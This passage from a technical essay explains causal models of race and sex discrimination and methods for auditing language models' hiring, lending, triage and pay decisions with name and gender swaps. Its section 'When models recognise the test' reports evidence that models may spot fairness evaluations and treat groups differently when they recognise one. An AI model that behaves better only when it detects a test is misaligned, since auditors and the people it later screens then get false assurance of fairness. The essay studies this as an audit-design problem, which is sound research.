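Weinberger defends the experiments on roughly these grounds, using Kohler-Hausmann's own example. In an imaginary society, Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else must step off the pavement for them. An anthropologist who thought that people were deferring to the capes would misunderstand the society. But if we gave a commoner a convincing cape and stick and other commoners stepped aside, we would learn that people treat Royals and commoners differently on pavements, even without a complete theory of royalty.

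Weinberger calls this a signal manipulation. Given a category C, a signal S that reliably tracks it, and an outcome Y, the experimenter changes the signal from the value it has under one category to the value it would have under the other. The name then varies as if the applicant's race had changed, even though the race stays the same, whereas an ordinary intervention would sever the link between signal and category and assign names without regard to race. The resulting difference in Y is the effect of the category through that signal. Weinberger therefore interprets the callback gap as an effect of race through the name.

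Weinberger compares race to the authenticity of a painting. People value authenticity because of social conventions, and nobody can turn a forgery into an original to see how the price changes. A dealer could, however, list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offered. The experiment would be informative because labels are usually accurate, but being authentic is not the same as being labeled authentic. Likewise, he argues, race can be a social construct without being identical to the signs of it.

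The same idea covers some studies in which nobody changes a name and the signal of race is blocked instead of altered. Researchers have compared the racial make-up of traffic stops by day and by night, assuming that police can rarely see a driver's race in the dark. A greater disparity in daylight suggests that officers use race when they can see it.

Signal manipulation works best when the list of signals is short and definite. If a résumé also names a historically Black university, changing "Jamal" to "Greg" may leave an employer thinking that the applicant is Black, and the measured gap will be too small. In face-to-face settings, the list can become endless. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics restaged it with the candidates' genders reversed and actors copying their words and gestures. Many spectators liked the male "Clinton" less than they had liked the original,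 partly because he smiled so much. Gender may still have affected reactions to the real debate, because people interpret a man's smile differently from a woman's. A fair comparison might require changing the smiles too, then the gestures, and eventually most of the performance. Weinberger concedes that at that point it no longer makes sense to ask about gender's separate effect.

He also concedes that his account can't separate race from class. The experimenter has to decide what belongs to race before choosing the signals.

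### Race as a summary of other variables

Mossé and colleagues think Weinberger avoids the constructivist objection by treating race too narrowly. To keep race separate from its signals, he has to count every troublesome characteristic, including university and social class, as a signal. That leaves race as little more than appearance and ancestry, which is not what constructivists mean by it.

Their alternative uses two causal models at different levels of detail. Suppose someone trains a bird to peck at anything red. The detailed model includes the exact shade, such as crimson or scarlet, while the simpler one includes only red and blue. A rule translates each shade into a colour. The simpler model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one if changing the shade and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then changing the colour. This condition is called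 causal consistency. Colour and shade never appear in the same model, so neither model breaks the modularity requirement.

For race, the detailed model contains characteristics such as appearance, ancestry, name, education and work history, and a rule based on a theory of race maps them to a racial category. A second rule maps each person to what would appear on their résumé. The experiment measures the effect of race if the two rules fit together so that

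P(callback | do(Race₁)) − P(callback | do(Race₂)) = P(callback | do(Résumé₁)) − P(callback | do(Résumé₂))

where the résumés differ only in the name. The equation holds exactly if every way of changing race has the same effect on callbacks, which is unlikely in practice. Mossé and colleagues therefore also allow approximate consistency, in which the average effect is close to nearly all the individual ones.

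For example, suppose that a Black name, a historically Black university and membership of a Black student society each reduce an applicant's chance of a callback by about 3 percentage points. Then it matters little which one the experimenter changes, and 3 points is a reasonable summary of the effect of race. If the reductions are instead 0, 3 and 6 points, the average is still 3, but it hides large differences between the characteristics. An experiment that changed only the name could then find a reduction of 0, 3 or 6 points, depending on which of these is the effect of the name.

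Experiments can partly answer whether the effects are similar enough. The finding that first names within a group are interchangeable supports consistency for names, but we would need similar experiments with universities, addresses and other characteristics to know whether consistency holds for them too.

Even perfect consistency would not settle whom the résumés represent. An education and work history typical of men called Greg might be unusual among men called Jamal, or there might be no Jamal who has it. According to Mossé and colleagues, the comparison can still be relevant if, for instance, we think that Black graduates of mostly White schools should have the same opportunities as their White classmates. That is a moral premise that the experiment does not establish.

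I think abstraction answers the claim that causal models can't represent a socially constructed category at all. The analyst must still decide what the category includes, but abstraction requires them to write that decision down, where critics can challenge it. Weinberger's simpler account seems sufficient for a single experiment on names. Abstraction is more useful for generalising from names to other ways race affects a decision.

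### Keeping race fixed and changing circumstances

In *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024) don't intervene on race. They keep a person's race and every equation in the model unchanged, and ask what different circumstances would have led to a different decision. These alternatives are called backtracking counterfactuals because they trace a different outcome back to different starting conditions. Since no equation changes, the method doesn't assume modularity.

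The analyst divides the background factors into those a person could change and those they couldn't, such as race. The analyst then considers the possible values of the changeable factors and keeps those that lead to the outcome of interest.

In one of their examples, qualification scores have a standard normal distribution in both groups. An employer hires everyone from the majority group, but hires people from the minority only if their score is above zero. The average score of the people hired is therefore 0 in the majority and about 0.8 in the minority. If both groups had equal opportunities, the distribution of scores among those hired would be the same. The difference of 0.8 standard deviations reflects the extra qualifications that the employer demands from the minority.

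Applied to the name experiments, this approach means estimating how much stronger a Black applicant's résumé would have to be to get as many callbacks as a White applicant's. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimate that an extra year of experience raises the callback rate by about 0.4 points, so a 3.2-point gap equals about eight years of experience. Eight more years may not be enough, because better credentials appeared to help Black names less than White names. Stronger résumés with Black names had a callback rate of 6.7%, still below the 8.5% for weaker résumés with White names.

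A disadvantage of the measure is that it also reflects inequality the decision-maker didn't cause. Bynum and colleagues tried it on the law-school data with four predictors, including a counterfactually fair one and one that made random predictions. When they counted the entrance exam score as part of a student's opportunity, none met their criterion, because the scores already differ between racial groups. They conclude that fairness would then require changing whatever causes that difference. This may be right as social policy, but race has no total effect on random predictions, so a criterion that such predictions fail isn't a good test of whether a classifier relies on race.

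### What an auditor could claim about a classifier

The choice between these accounts affects what an auditor can report, as the lender's original classifier shows. Its input flip had an average effect of 20 points, and the total effect of sex was 30. The same arguments apply to sex as to race, and they allow the auditor to make different claims:

| If the auditor studies... | The auditor could claim that... |
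| --- | --- |
| only treatments that someone can assign | changing the sex field changes approvals by 20 points; the 30-point figure isn't an effect |
| perceived sex | sex as the lender records it has a 20-point effect, with salary already settled |
| a bundle of parts | the sex field and salary each have their own effect, but sex has no single overall effect |
| unequal conditions | giving women the same salaries as men would raise their approval rate from 36% to 44% and narrow the gap from 30 points to 22 |
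| sex in a causal model | sex has a total effect of 30 points, if the equations are right |
| sex as a social status | approvals depend on the sex field and on salary; whether this is sex discrimination requires further argument |
| a signal of sex | sex has a 20-point effect through the recorded field |
| sex as a summary of other variables | sex has one overall effect, if the different ways of changing it have similar effects |
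| circumstances, with sex fixed | even if every woman had a high salary, the lender would approve only 60% of them |

The auditor can confirm that flipping the sex field changes approvals by 20 points by running the classifier, so nobody in this debate needs to dispute it. They disagree mainly about salary, which matters more once the lender deletes the sex field and retrains, because salary is then the only path left from sex to the prediction. An auditor who studies only assignable treatments, perceived sex or the recorded field would now find no effect of sex. Pearl's approach still gives a total effect of 10 points, and equalising salaries would close the gap completely. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would reject calculating a total effect, but their argument is no reason to clear the lender, because if lower pay is part of what it means to be a woman in that society, a classifier that penalises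 low pay may still be acting on sex.

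## Swapping names and pronouns in language-model inputs

A large language model that screens job applications usually receives them as text, with no field for race or sex, so an auditor changes cues such as names and pronouns instead. This resembles the experiments on employers, but has the advantage that the auditor can test both versions of a résumé on the same model, in separate sessions and as often as they like. An employer would notice receiving the same résumé under two names.

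### Why pairs need no adjustment

The auditor makes two versions of each text, one with each cue. The two sets of texts therefore contain the same work histories, so unlike in the census data, there are no confounders to adjust for. As with any input flip, the auditor sees both predictions for every text.

The estimate of the average effect is the mean of the paired differences. Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 applications, each once with a man's name and once with a woman's. The model accepts only the man in 60 pairs and only the woman in 40, and it makes the same decision in the other 900. Score the differences as +1, −1 and 0:

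- The mean difference is (60 − 40) / 1,000 = 0.02.
- The variance of the differences is (60 + 40) / 1,000 − 0.02² = 0.0996.
- The standard error is √(0.0996 / 1,000), or about 0.010.
- The 95% interval is 0.02 ± 1.96 × 0.010, or about 0.000 to 0.040.

McNemar's test uses only the 100 pairs with different decisions. If the model were equally likely to favour men or women in these pairs, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would occur about 6% of the time. The evidence that the model favours men is therefore borderline.

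Pairing makes the estimate much more precise. If the auditor had instead put men's names on 1,000 applications and women's names on 1,000 different ones, and the model accepted about half of all applications, the standard error would be 0.022. This unpaired design would need about five times as many responses from the model to match the precision of the paired design.

The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. Pairs that share a job advertisement or a name are not independent, so an auditor should treat the advertisement or name as the unit when calculating the interval.

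### Hiring decisions from 14 models

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied this design to 14 models. They created four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, giving 24,024 pairs per model. The candidates in a pair had the same education, employment history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The model saw one candidate at a time and answered yes or no on whether to offer a telephone interview.

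GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, accepted only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. The difference is 510 of 24,024 pairs, or 2.1 percentage points, the same gap Kline and colleagues found among large American employers. The formula above gives a 95% interval of 1.8 to 2.4 points. Gao and colleagues got nearly the same interval by resampling whole advertisements, so the overlap between pairs barely affects it.

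None of the 13 models from 2024 or later significantly favoured White names. Seven favoured Black names by 0.6 to 3.0 points, and these differences remained significant after correcting for the number of models tested. There was weaker evidence that two more favoured Black names, and the other four showed no significant difference. The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while 10 of the 12 later models with gender results favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

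Gao and colleagues suggest that the companies' later training methods first pushed models past neutrality and then closer to it. The bias did reverse direction between GPT-3.5-turbo and its successors, but one model is weak evidence about a whole generation. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven models of about the same age, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Together, the models were about 14% more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé.

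Most of the same models still recommended lower pay for women, so the sign of an effect can depend on the question. It can also depend on the job. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, gave six small models job advertisements written in different styles. Advertisements with words such as "competitive" and "decisive" and matching job titles lowered female candidates' scores, and a more cooperative style partly reversed this.

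Yes-or-no questions can also miss differences that appear only in longer answers. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that a standard form of training improved a model's answers overall but widened the difference in quality between its answers to demographic versions of the same prompt.

### Rating, deciding and ranking

Audits might disagree because they ask questions in different formats. In *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), 14 models allocating charitable aid favoured minority claimants when rating requests one at a time but penalised some minority groups when ranking requests side by side.

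In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Moonshot and Alibaba. For each field, they paired each of 12 invented profiles with 40 names, five for each combination of four races and two genders. The models rated profiles from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked four candidates at a time, with ties allowed.

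Vohra and Ravikiran compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White names, and women's names with men's. Testing these four contrasts in three fields and three formats gave 36 differences. About two would be significant at the 5% level by chance alone, so they corrected for the number of tests. None of the 36 differences was significant after the correction, and the reversal did not appear in any of the three fields.

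A candidate's position in the list seemed to affect their ranking about as much as membership in any group did. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest group effect was 0.049. The difference between the two could be due to chance. Position can't explain the group results, because the names rotated through the positions, but it would affect the rankings of an employer who always listed applicants in the same order.

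Confounding can return even when the auditor assigns the names. In a side experiment, Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions for some of the hiring profiles and gave each profile only some of the names. By accident, Black names went to weaker profiles, which averaged 2.96 under the original instructions, compared with 3.39 for the profiles with White names. One rewording then appeared to put Black applicants 0.32 points behind White applicants. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same profiles under both instructions, the effect of the rewording on the racial gap was −0.01.

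### Could the audit have missed a bias?

Auditors who find no bias should report the smallest bias their audit could have detected. Vohra and Ravikiran checked this by adding differences of known size between groups to the triage rankings and rerunning their analysis.

| Planted difference | Difference recovered | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
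| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis clearly detects the two larger planted differences but can't distinguish the two smaller ones from zero. The largest ranking penalty that Lukk reported was 0.067 places, so the planted differences don't show that the audit would have detected a penalty of that size. They also test only the statistical analysis. If a model doesn't associate a name with a race, the audit will find no bias however the model treats race, and planting a difference in its rankings won't reveal this problem.

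Equivalence tests give stronger evidence. An ordinary test starts from the assumption of no effect, so a small or noisy study can easily find nothing. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the effect is at least as large as some margin, and the data have to rule this out. In practice, the 90% interval for the effect must lie entirely within the margin on both sides of zero. Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's published effects as margins, 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 places for rankings:

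- For hiring ratings, the far end of the interval was 0.084 points, just inside the margin.
- For hiring rankings, the first sample was too small. After Vohra and Ravikiran added 12,000 ranked candidates, the far end was 0.052 places, also inside the margin.
- For rankings in lending and triage, the smallest effects the audit could reliably detect were 0.13 and 0.23 places, so it neither found nor excluded a penalty of the published size.

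These bounds do not rule out a small effect. Black names received hiring ratings 0.047 points higher than White names, with a 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.092, and the lending result was almost the same. Neither difference was statistically significant after correction for 36 tests, but together they suggest a slight advantage for Black names in ratings.

### When models recognise the test

When the four applications in a ranking were identical except for names associated with different races, the models ranked them equal every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The instructions allowed ties and the candidates had the same qualifications, so these rankings don't show whether the models are racially biased, or whether they changed their behaviour because the test was obvious.

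The ranking results above therefore come from disguised tests, in which the four candidates had different qualifications. Across many rankings, each race appeared equally often at each level of quality, so the auditor could still compare the groups.

To check whether the disguise worked, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model its earlier request and asked what the request was for. When the models answered in their own words, they described 89% of the undisguised rankings as tests of fairness or bias, but only 2% of the disguised ones. When they chose from a list that included "a test of fairness", the figures were 100% and 70%. The 70% is not credible, because the models also chose that option for 74% of disguised rankings whose names all came from the same group. Offering the answer evidently encouraged the models to give it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found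 more generally that such questions can work well for one model but do little better than chance on another.

A model that recognises a test may respond to names differently than it does in real use. Suppose a model favours one group by 5 percentage points, but treats the groups equally whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of the auditor's requests as tests, the audit will measure an effect of 0.2 × 5 = 1 point. This paired estimate is correct for the auditor's requests but too low for requests from an employer.

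Some evidence suggests that this happens. Lukk found biases several times larger in disguised audits than in transparent ones, although the two kinds also differ in other ways. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested the effect more directly by telling models that a prompt was part of an evaluation. This greatly reduced a bias, though the task was about donations rather than demographic groups. When they weren't told this, most models showed little or no sign of suspecting a test.

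The models rarely described the disguised hiring rankings as tests, so test recognition is a less likely explanation for the absence of a ranking penalty. The models may still have recognised a test without saying so, and this could have affected their behaviour.

### What else changes with the name

Some audits change more than a name. In November 2026, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues published *Before a Human Reads the Name*, a study of 2,484 anonymous résumés. They made 12 versions of each résumé, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and kept the work history, education and skills the same. Five mostly older models estimated a salary for every version twice, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior human resources expert.

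The male versions got higher average salaries in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%. But the versions differed in their descriptions as well as in name, title and pronouns. For example, a male candidate might be described as "decisive" and a female one as "empathetic". The gap is therefore the combined effect of all these differences.

To separate its parts, Keita and colleagues took 300 résumés and combined each kind of name line with each kind of description. This table shows the effect on salary in the recruiter role, as a percentage of the female average:

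| Model | Male name, title and pronouns | Male-coded description | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.4 (not significant) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Llama | 1.3 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Mistral | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.7 |

In the senior role, the name line had a significant effect only for Llama, while the descriptions affected all four models. An auditor who tested the name and description only in combination would have concluded that GPT-4o-mini gives men higher pay estimates, even though its estimates responded to the description and showed no detectable response to the name.

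Whether the treatment should include the description depends on the effect being measured. If women's real applications contain warmer language, the influence of that language is part of the total effect of sex, but not part of the effect of a name.

Even cues meant to convey only race can have different effects on a model's answers. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, legal or salary advice. They signalled the user's race with a first name, a dialect, an earlier conversation or an explicit statement, and measured how each cue changed the answers compared with no cue.

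The changes for Black and White users had a correlation of 0.98 when the same kind of cue signalled race, but the changes for users of the same race had a correlation of only 0.66 when the kinds of cue differed. The kind of cue thus mattered more than the race it signalled. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, even the direction of the racial difference depended on the cue.

However, three lists with few names in common changed the answers in nearly the same way, which fits the earlier finding that employers treat names within a group alike. Mossé and colleagues propose treating race as a summary of other variables, which requires that different ways of changing race have similar effects. In these models they don't, so an audit based on names measures the effect of names and can't support a conclusion about race in general.

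### Is a gender swap more than a paraphrase?

Statisticians call this problem multiple versions of a treatment. "Make the patient a woman" could mean changing "he" to "she", "man" to "woman" or "John" to "Mary". Write Ŷ(a, v) for the prediction when the text conveys attribute a through wording v. If the wording makes no difference, the attribute has a single effect. If it does, the auditor can estimate only an average over the wordings in the audit:

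Σ (E[Ŷ(1, v)] − E[Ŷ(0, v)]) · P(v)

where P(v) is the share of texts that use wording v. There is also no way to change the attribute without changing some words, and language models can be sensitive to any change of words.

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested gender swaps against paraphrases on 919 medical exam questions for which the patient's gender should be irrelevant. A small DeepSeek model changed 14.9% of its answers when every gendered word was swapped and 14.1% when one sentence in each question was merely paraphrased, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 14.9% rate alone is therefore not strong evidence of gender bias. A larger model changed fewer answers overall, but slightly more after the gender swap (7.4%) than after the paraphrase (6.0%).

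Their method uses the paraphrase as a kind of placebo:

1. Swap the gendered words and record what share of the text changes.
2. Have another language model paraphrase the original text, changing about the same share without altering the meaning.
3. For each text, measure how far each edit moves the probabilities of the possible answers, and subtract the paraphrase's figure from the swap's.
4. Test whether the average difference is greater than zero.

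Matching the size of the edits is important. In one test of edits meant to preserve meaning, raising the share of changed text from 5% to 60% raised the flip rate from 6% to 14%.

Yang and colleagues then re-examined MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions, each with three yes-or-no questions about care. An earlier study had concluded that models respond to the patient's gender and style of writing. Yang and colleagues tested four edits: swapping gender, removing it, adding expressions of uncertainty and adding "colorful" language. Across three questions, two models and five measures of change, they ran 120 tests. Only five were significant, all for colorful language in the smaller model and none for gender.

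The method can detect a strong effect. When the question was "Is this patient male?", the share of the smaller model's answers that changed was 84 percentage points higher after a gender swap than after a paraphrase. But with only 100 descriptions, the method could easily miss a weak effect. A paraphrase may also alter the medical meaning slightly, so the gender swap has to change more answers to show an effect.

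### Many flips, little average effect

As before, flips in opposite directions cancel out in the average effect. Take the example of 1,000 applications, but with ten times as many, and suppose the auditor also paraphrases each one:

| Per 10,000 pairs | Acceptances gained | Acceptances lost | Flip rate | Average effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Woman's name changed to a man's | 600 | 400 | 10% | 0.02 |
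| Original changed to a paraphrase | 500 | 500 | 10% | 0 |

The paraphrase changes one decision in ten but favours no group on average. A model that is sensitive to wording will have a high flip rate for almost any edit, whether or not the model favours a group. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, the smaller of the two Llama models made different decisions for the two names in 15% of pairs. The decision favoured the Black name in roughly 2,180 of these pairs and the other name in roughly 1,460, so the average effect was only 3 percentage points.

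The name change has an effect even though its flip rate is no higher than the paraphrase's. With 10,000 pairs, the 95% interval for the effect is 0.014 to 0.026. An auditor who compared only the flip rates would miss this effect, because the paraphrase baseline shows whether an edit causes an unusual amount of change, not whether the change favours one group.

Yang and colleagues did measure direction in another test, in which two Qwen models chose whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. Some swaps turned men into women and others turned women into men, so any effect of the editing itself cancels out. Changing a biography to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, a result far too strong to be chance. Yet swapping gender changed the larger model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. The models were very confident, with log-odds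 typically differing by 15 or more between biographies, so a shift of 0.5 rarely changes the answer. For a borderline biography, the same shift would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%.

The direction of change also matters in their reanalysis of DiscrimEval, a set of 70 scenarios involving decisions such as loan approvals. In the larger Llama model, describing the person as Black instead of White raised the log-odds of a favourable decision by an average of 1.00. None of the 14 comparisons of race, gender or age differed significantly from the paraphrase baseline. But these tests compared the size of the changes, not their direction, so they do not establish whether the model systematically favours some groups.

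A signed effect can be measured only when one answer is better for the person than another. This is true of loan decisions and salaries but usually not of a choice between four diagnoses, so a flip rate or a similar measure suits the medical exam questions better.

### When nothing changes except the answer

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same prompt. Keita and colleagues also asked the models for job recommendations. In a small test with GPT-4o-mini, the top five jobs for the male and female versions of a résumé had an overlap of 0.53, where 1 means identical lists. The overlap between two answers to the same prompt was 0.52, so changing the gender altered the lists no more than repeating the prompt did.

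Re-running the prompt is a weaker control than paraphrasing it. In the MedPerturb data, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model produced more change than re-running the original prompt, but 12 of those 14 did not produce significantly more change than a paraphrase.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, presented each case with eight patient identities, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, which they either stated outright or signalled by a name. To reduce randomness, they compared each identity with a White man on the same case and, where the system allowed it, with the same random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices.

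Across 17 models, none of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Equivalence tests on 50 cases written by clinicians bounded the difference in pain ratings to within a quarter of a point on a scale from 0 to 10 for 237 of 238 comparisons. The results for opioids were much less precise, and the first part of the study couldn't rule out differences of about 20 percentage points.

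That part used only six cases, and asking a model the same questions again doesn't add cases. If there is no effect, each case is equally likely to favour either patient, so all 2⁶ = 64 patterns of signs are equally likely. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/64, or about 0.03. Correcting for seven comparisons requires a value below 0.05/7, or about 0.007, so no case-level result could have been significant.

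Young and Matthews found that swapping a patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of triage decisions by five models. They later cited a study in which a clinical system changed 8.7% of its decisions, and 17.9% of its decisions about controlled drugs, when researchers repeated the same prompt. The lower end of the triage range could therefore be mostly noise.

In the pain study, the choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's identity. The White male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and settings.

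## Résumés built from population statistics: total effects in automated screening

Real men and women who apply for the same job differ in education and experience, partly because of their sex, and a name swap leaves out these differences. If women in an occupation have less experience because they more often take time off to care for children, a screening model that gives higher scores for experience will score them lower on average. To estimate the total effect, an auditor needs applicants whose qualifications differ between groups as they do in the population.

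Yu and colleagues built PopResume, a set of 60,884 invented résumés based on population statistics, for American nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. Language models score each résumé from 0 to 100 for its fit with a job description. Four models read the résumés as text and four read them as images, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in both groups. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

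### Building applicants from surveys

Each applicant starts as a real respondent to a census survey, and other sources supply what the survey lacks:

| Part of the profile | Source | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sex, race, age, state, education | American Community Survey, 2023 | Taken together from one respondent aged 18 to 44 |
| Years of experience | Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which follows the same households over time | Everything in the row above, and occupation |
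| First name | Social Security records | Sex and age |
| Surname | 2010 census | Race |

A program then turns the profile into a résumé by fixed rules. For example, it calculates the graduation year from age and degree, and gives people with more experience more past jobs. It picks invented schools, employers and job descriptions from lists for each occupation.

These rules limit what the total effect can include. Black and White applicants with the same degree get their schools from the same list, so the total effect leaves out any effect of race through the choice of school. First names don't depend on race either, so a White woman in PopResume is as likely to be called Lakisha as a Black woman of the same age. This removes the signal that Bertrand and Mullainathan used in their experiment on employers. Only the surname and the state can still indicate an applicant's race.

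Yu and colleagues point out in the dataset's documentation that everyone in the data already works in the occupation. The total effect therefore leaves out sex's influence on who becomes a nurse or a construction labourer. Selection may also distort the total effect somewhat, as with the arrest records, because women who become construction labourers may be unusual in ways that affect their experience.

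### Splitting the indirect effect

The causal graph is the standard fairness model, with sex or race as the attribute A and age among the confounders. Yu and colleagues divide the mediators into qualifications B (education and experience) and proxies R (name and address). They call the effect through B the business-necessity path and the effect through R the redlining path, after the practice of refusing services to certain neighbourhoods. Both are path-specific effects, meaning effects that follow only some causal paths.

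The size of each path's effect can depend on which set of mediators the analyst changes first. Suppose a model gives these average scores when A = 1 (male) throughout:

| | Women's names and addresses | Men's names and addresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women's qualifications | 70 | 69 |
| Men's qualifications | 73 | 74 |

Changing from women's to men's qualifications adds 3 points if the names are still women's, and 5 if they are already men's. Yu and colleagues average the two orders, so the effect through qualifications is 4 points. In symbols, with subscripts for the group that B and R come from:

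effect through B = ½ (E[Ŷ(1, B₁, R₁)] − E[Ŷ(1, B₀, R₁)]) + ½ (E[Ŷ(1, B₁, R₀)] − E[Ŷ(1, B₀, R₀)])

The effect through R has the same form with the roles exchanged. Here it is the average of −1 and +1, which is zero. The two effects always add up to the indirect effect, which is 74 − 70 = 4 in this example. The zero is misleading because names do affect the model's predictions. The model rates résumés with men's qualifications higher when they have men's names, and the others higher when they have women's names.

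Computing these quantities requires an assumption about how the two sets of mediators are related. Yu and colleagues say that each may influence the other, but their formulas let qualifications depend on name and address, not the reverse. This assumption is questionable for addresses, since people also move to another state because of their degree.

### Estimating the effect of one path

The estimator is adapted from one used in medicine. Pulse oximeters tend to overestimate blood oxygen in patients with dark skin. Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, estimated the effect of race on mechanical ventilation through oxygen readings alone. They found little effect on whether patients were put on a ventilator and a larger effect on how long they stayed on it.

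For résumés, the quantity that needs the new formula is E[Ŷ(1, B₁, R₀)], the average score of men who have men's qualifications but women's names and addresses. The steps are:

1. Using the men's résumés, predict the score from name, address and confounders. Call this prediction m(R, Z).
2. For each value of the confounders, average m over the names and addresses that women have. Call the result g(Z).
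3. Average g over everyone.
4. Correct both predictions with their errors on held-out résumés, as in the doubly robust estimator for the census data. Men whose names and addresses are common among women get more weight in the correction.

In one line, the estimate is the average over all résumés of

w · (Ŷ − m(R, Z)) + v · (m(R, Z) − g(Z)) + g(Z)

where the weights are

- for men, w = P(A = 0 | R, Z) / [P(A = 1 | R, Z) · P(A = 0 | Z)] and v = 0;
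- for women, w = 0 and v = 1 / P(A = 0 | Z).

Yu and colleagues' version also includes a regression on qualifications. It cancels out of this term because the men keep men's qualifications, but it remains in the term for women's qualifications with men's names. Yu and colleagues fit every model with boosted decision trees, on four fifths of the data at a time, and calculate 95% intervals by resampling.

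### The results

With five occupations, three formats (text, image, and image with a photograph), two attributes and four models for each format, there are 120 evaluations. In 80 of them the résumé has no photograph and no field for sex or race. Yu and colleagues count an effect as present if its 95% interval excludes zero, and describe five overlapping patterns:

| Pattern | Evaluations |
| --- | --- |
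| Direct effect, although the résumé has no photograph or demographic field | 49 of 80 |
| No clear total effect, but direct and indirect effects in opposite directions | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 |
| Effect through name and address only | 6 of 120 |
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |

The total effects are mostly small. For sex, without photographs, 32 of the 40 intervals exclude zero, and exactly half of those 32 favour men. Only ten of the 40 estimates exceed one point out of 100. The direction depends partly on the job. Seven of the eight models favoured male accountants, while five favoured female teachers. The largest effects of race came from Mistral's model, which scored White applicants 0.8 to 4.3 points lower than others in every occupation except construction. (The "others" combine Black and Asian applicants, so opposite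 effects on the two groups could cancel.)

In Llama's scores for software developers, the indirect path through qualifications raised men's scores by 2.8 points, and the one through names and addresses lowered them by 1.5. The direct effect was indistinguishable from zero, and the total effect was 1.2 points in men's favour. A name swap would have measured only part of the path through names and addresses, which works against men.

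### A direct effect that should be zero

Yu and colleagues interpret the 49 direct effects as discrimination by models that infer sex or race from names or education and then use it, but in their own graph an effect through the name is indirect. The program generates each résumé from the name, state, education, experience and age, plus random choices unrelated to sex. If all of these stay the same, changing the applicant's sex doesn't change the text, so the model has no basis for a different score. The true direct effect is therefore zero in all 80 evaluations, as it was for the lender that deleted its sex field.

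The 80 evaluations therefore test the estimator against a known answer. If the 95% intervals were reliable, about four would exclude zero by chance, but 49 did.

One likely reason is that the estimator doesn't use the variables in the form the models receive. To avoid rare categories, Yu and colleagues reduced seven levels of education to three, putting two-year associate's degrees and four-year bachelor's degrees in the same group. Suppose a model gives 60 points to applicants with an associate's degree and 80 to those with a bachelor's, regardless of sex. If 40% of the women in this group and 30% of the men have an associate's degree, the women average 72 points and the men 74. An estimator given only the group will attribute the 2-point difference to sex.

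The same happens with names. The estimator's only information about a first name is whether it is typical of women, typical of men or neutral. A name counts as typical of one sex if at least 75% of the people who have it are of that sex. Most women in the "female" category probably have names that almost no man has. The few men in it are more likely to have names near the 75% threshold, and a model that reads the full name may respond differently to those names.

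Those few men can also make the estimate unstable. First names nearly determine sex, which comes close to violating positivity. Suppose half the accountants are women, and 98% of accountants of each sex have a name typical of their sex. To represent men with women's names, the formula gives each man with a female-typical name a weight of 0.98 / (0.02 × 0.5) = 98, and every other man a weight of about 0.04. Men with female-typical names are 1% of the sample but receive 98% of the weight. Among PopResume's 7,784 accountants, that would be 78 résumés. The outcome model is also fitted on few such men, so it has to extrapolate from men with men's names. Zhang and colleagues warn that small probabilities in the denominator can make the variance very large, and propose dividing each weight by the average weight to make the estimate more stable.

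The appendix supports this explanation for sex. Of the 49 direct effects, 26 are for sex and 23 for race:

| Evaluations without a photograph | Sex | Race |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct effects whose interval excludes zero | 26 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| Median size of those effects, in points | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Median width of the direct effect's interval, relative to the total effect's | 3.4 times | 1.3 times |

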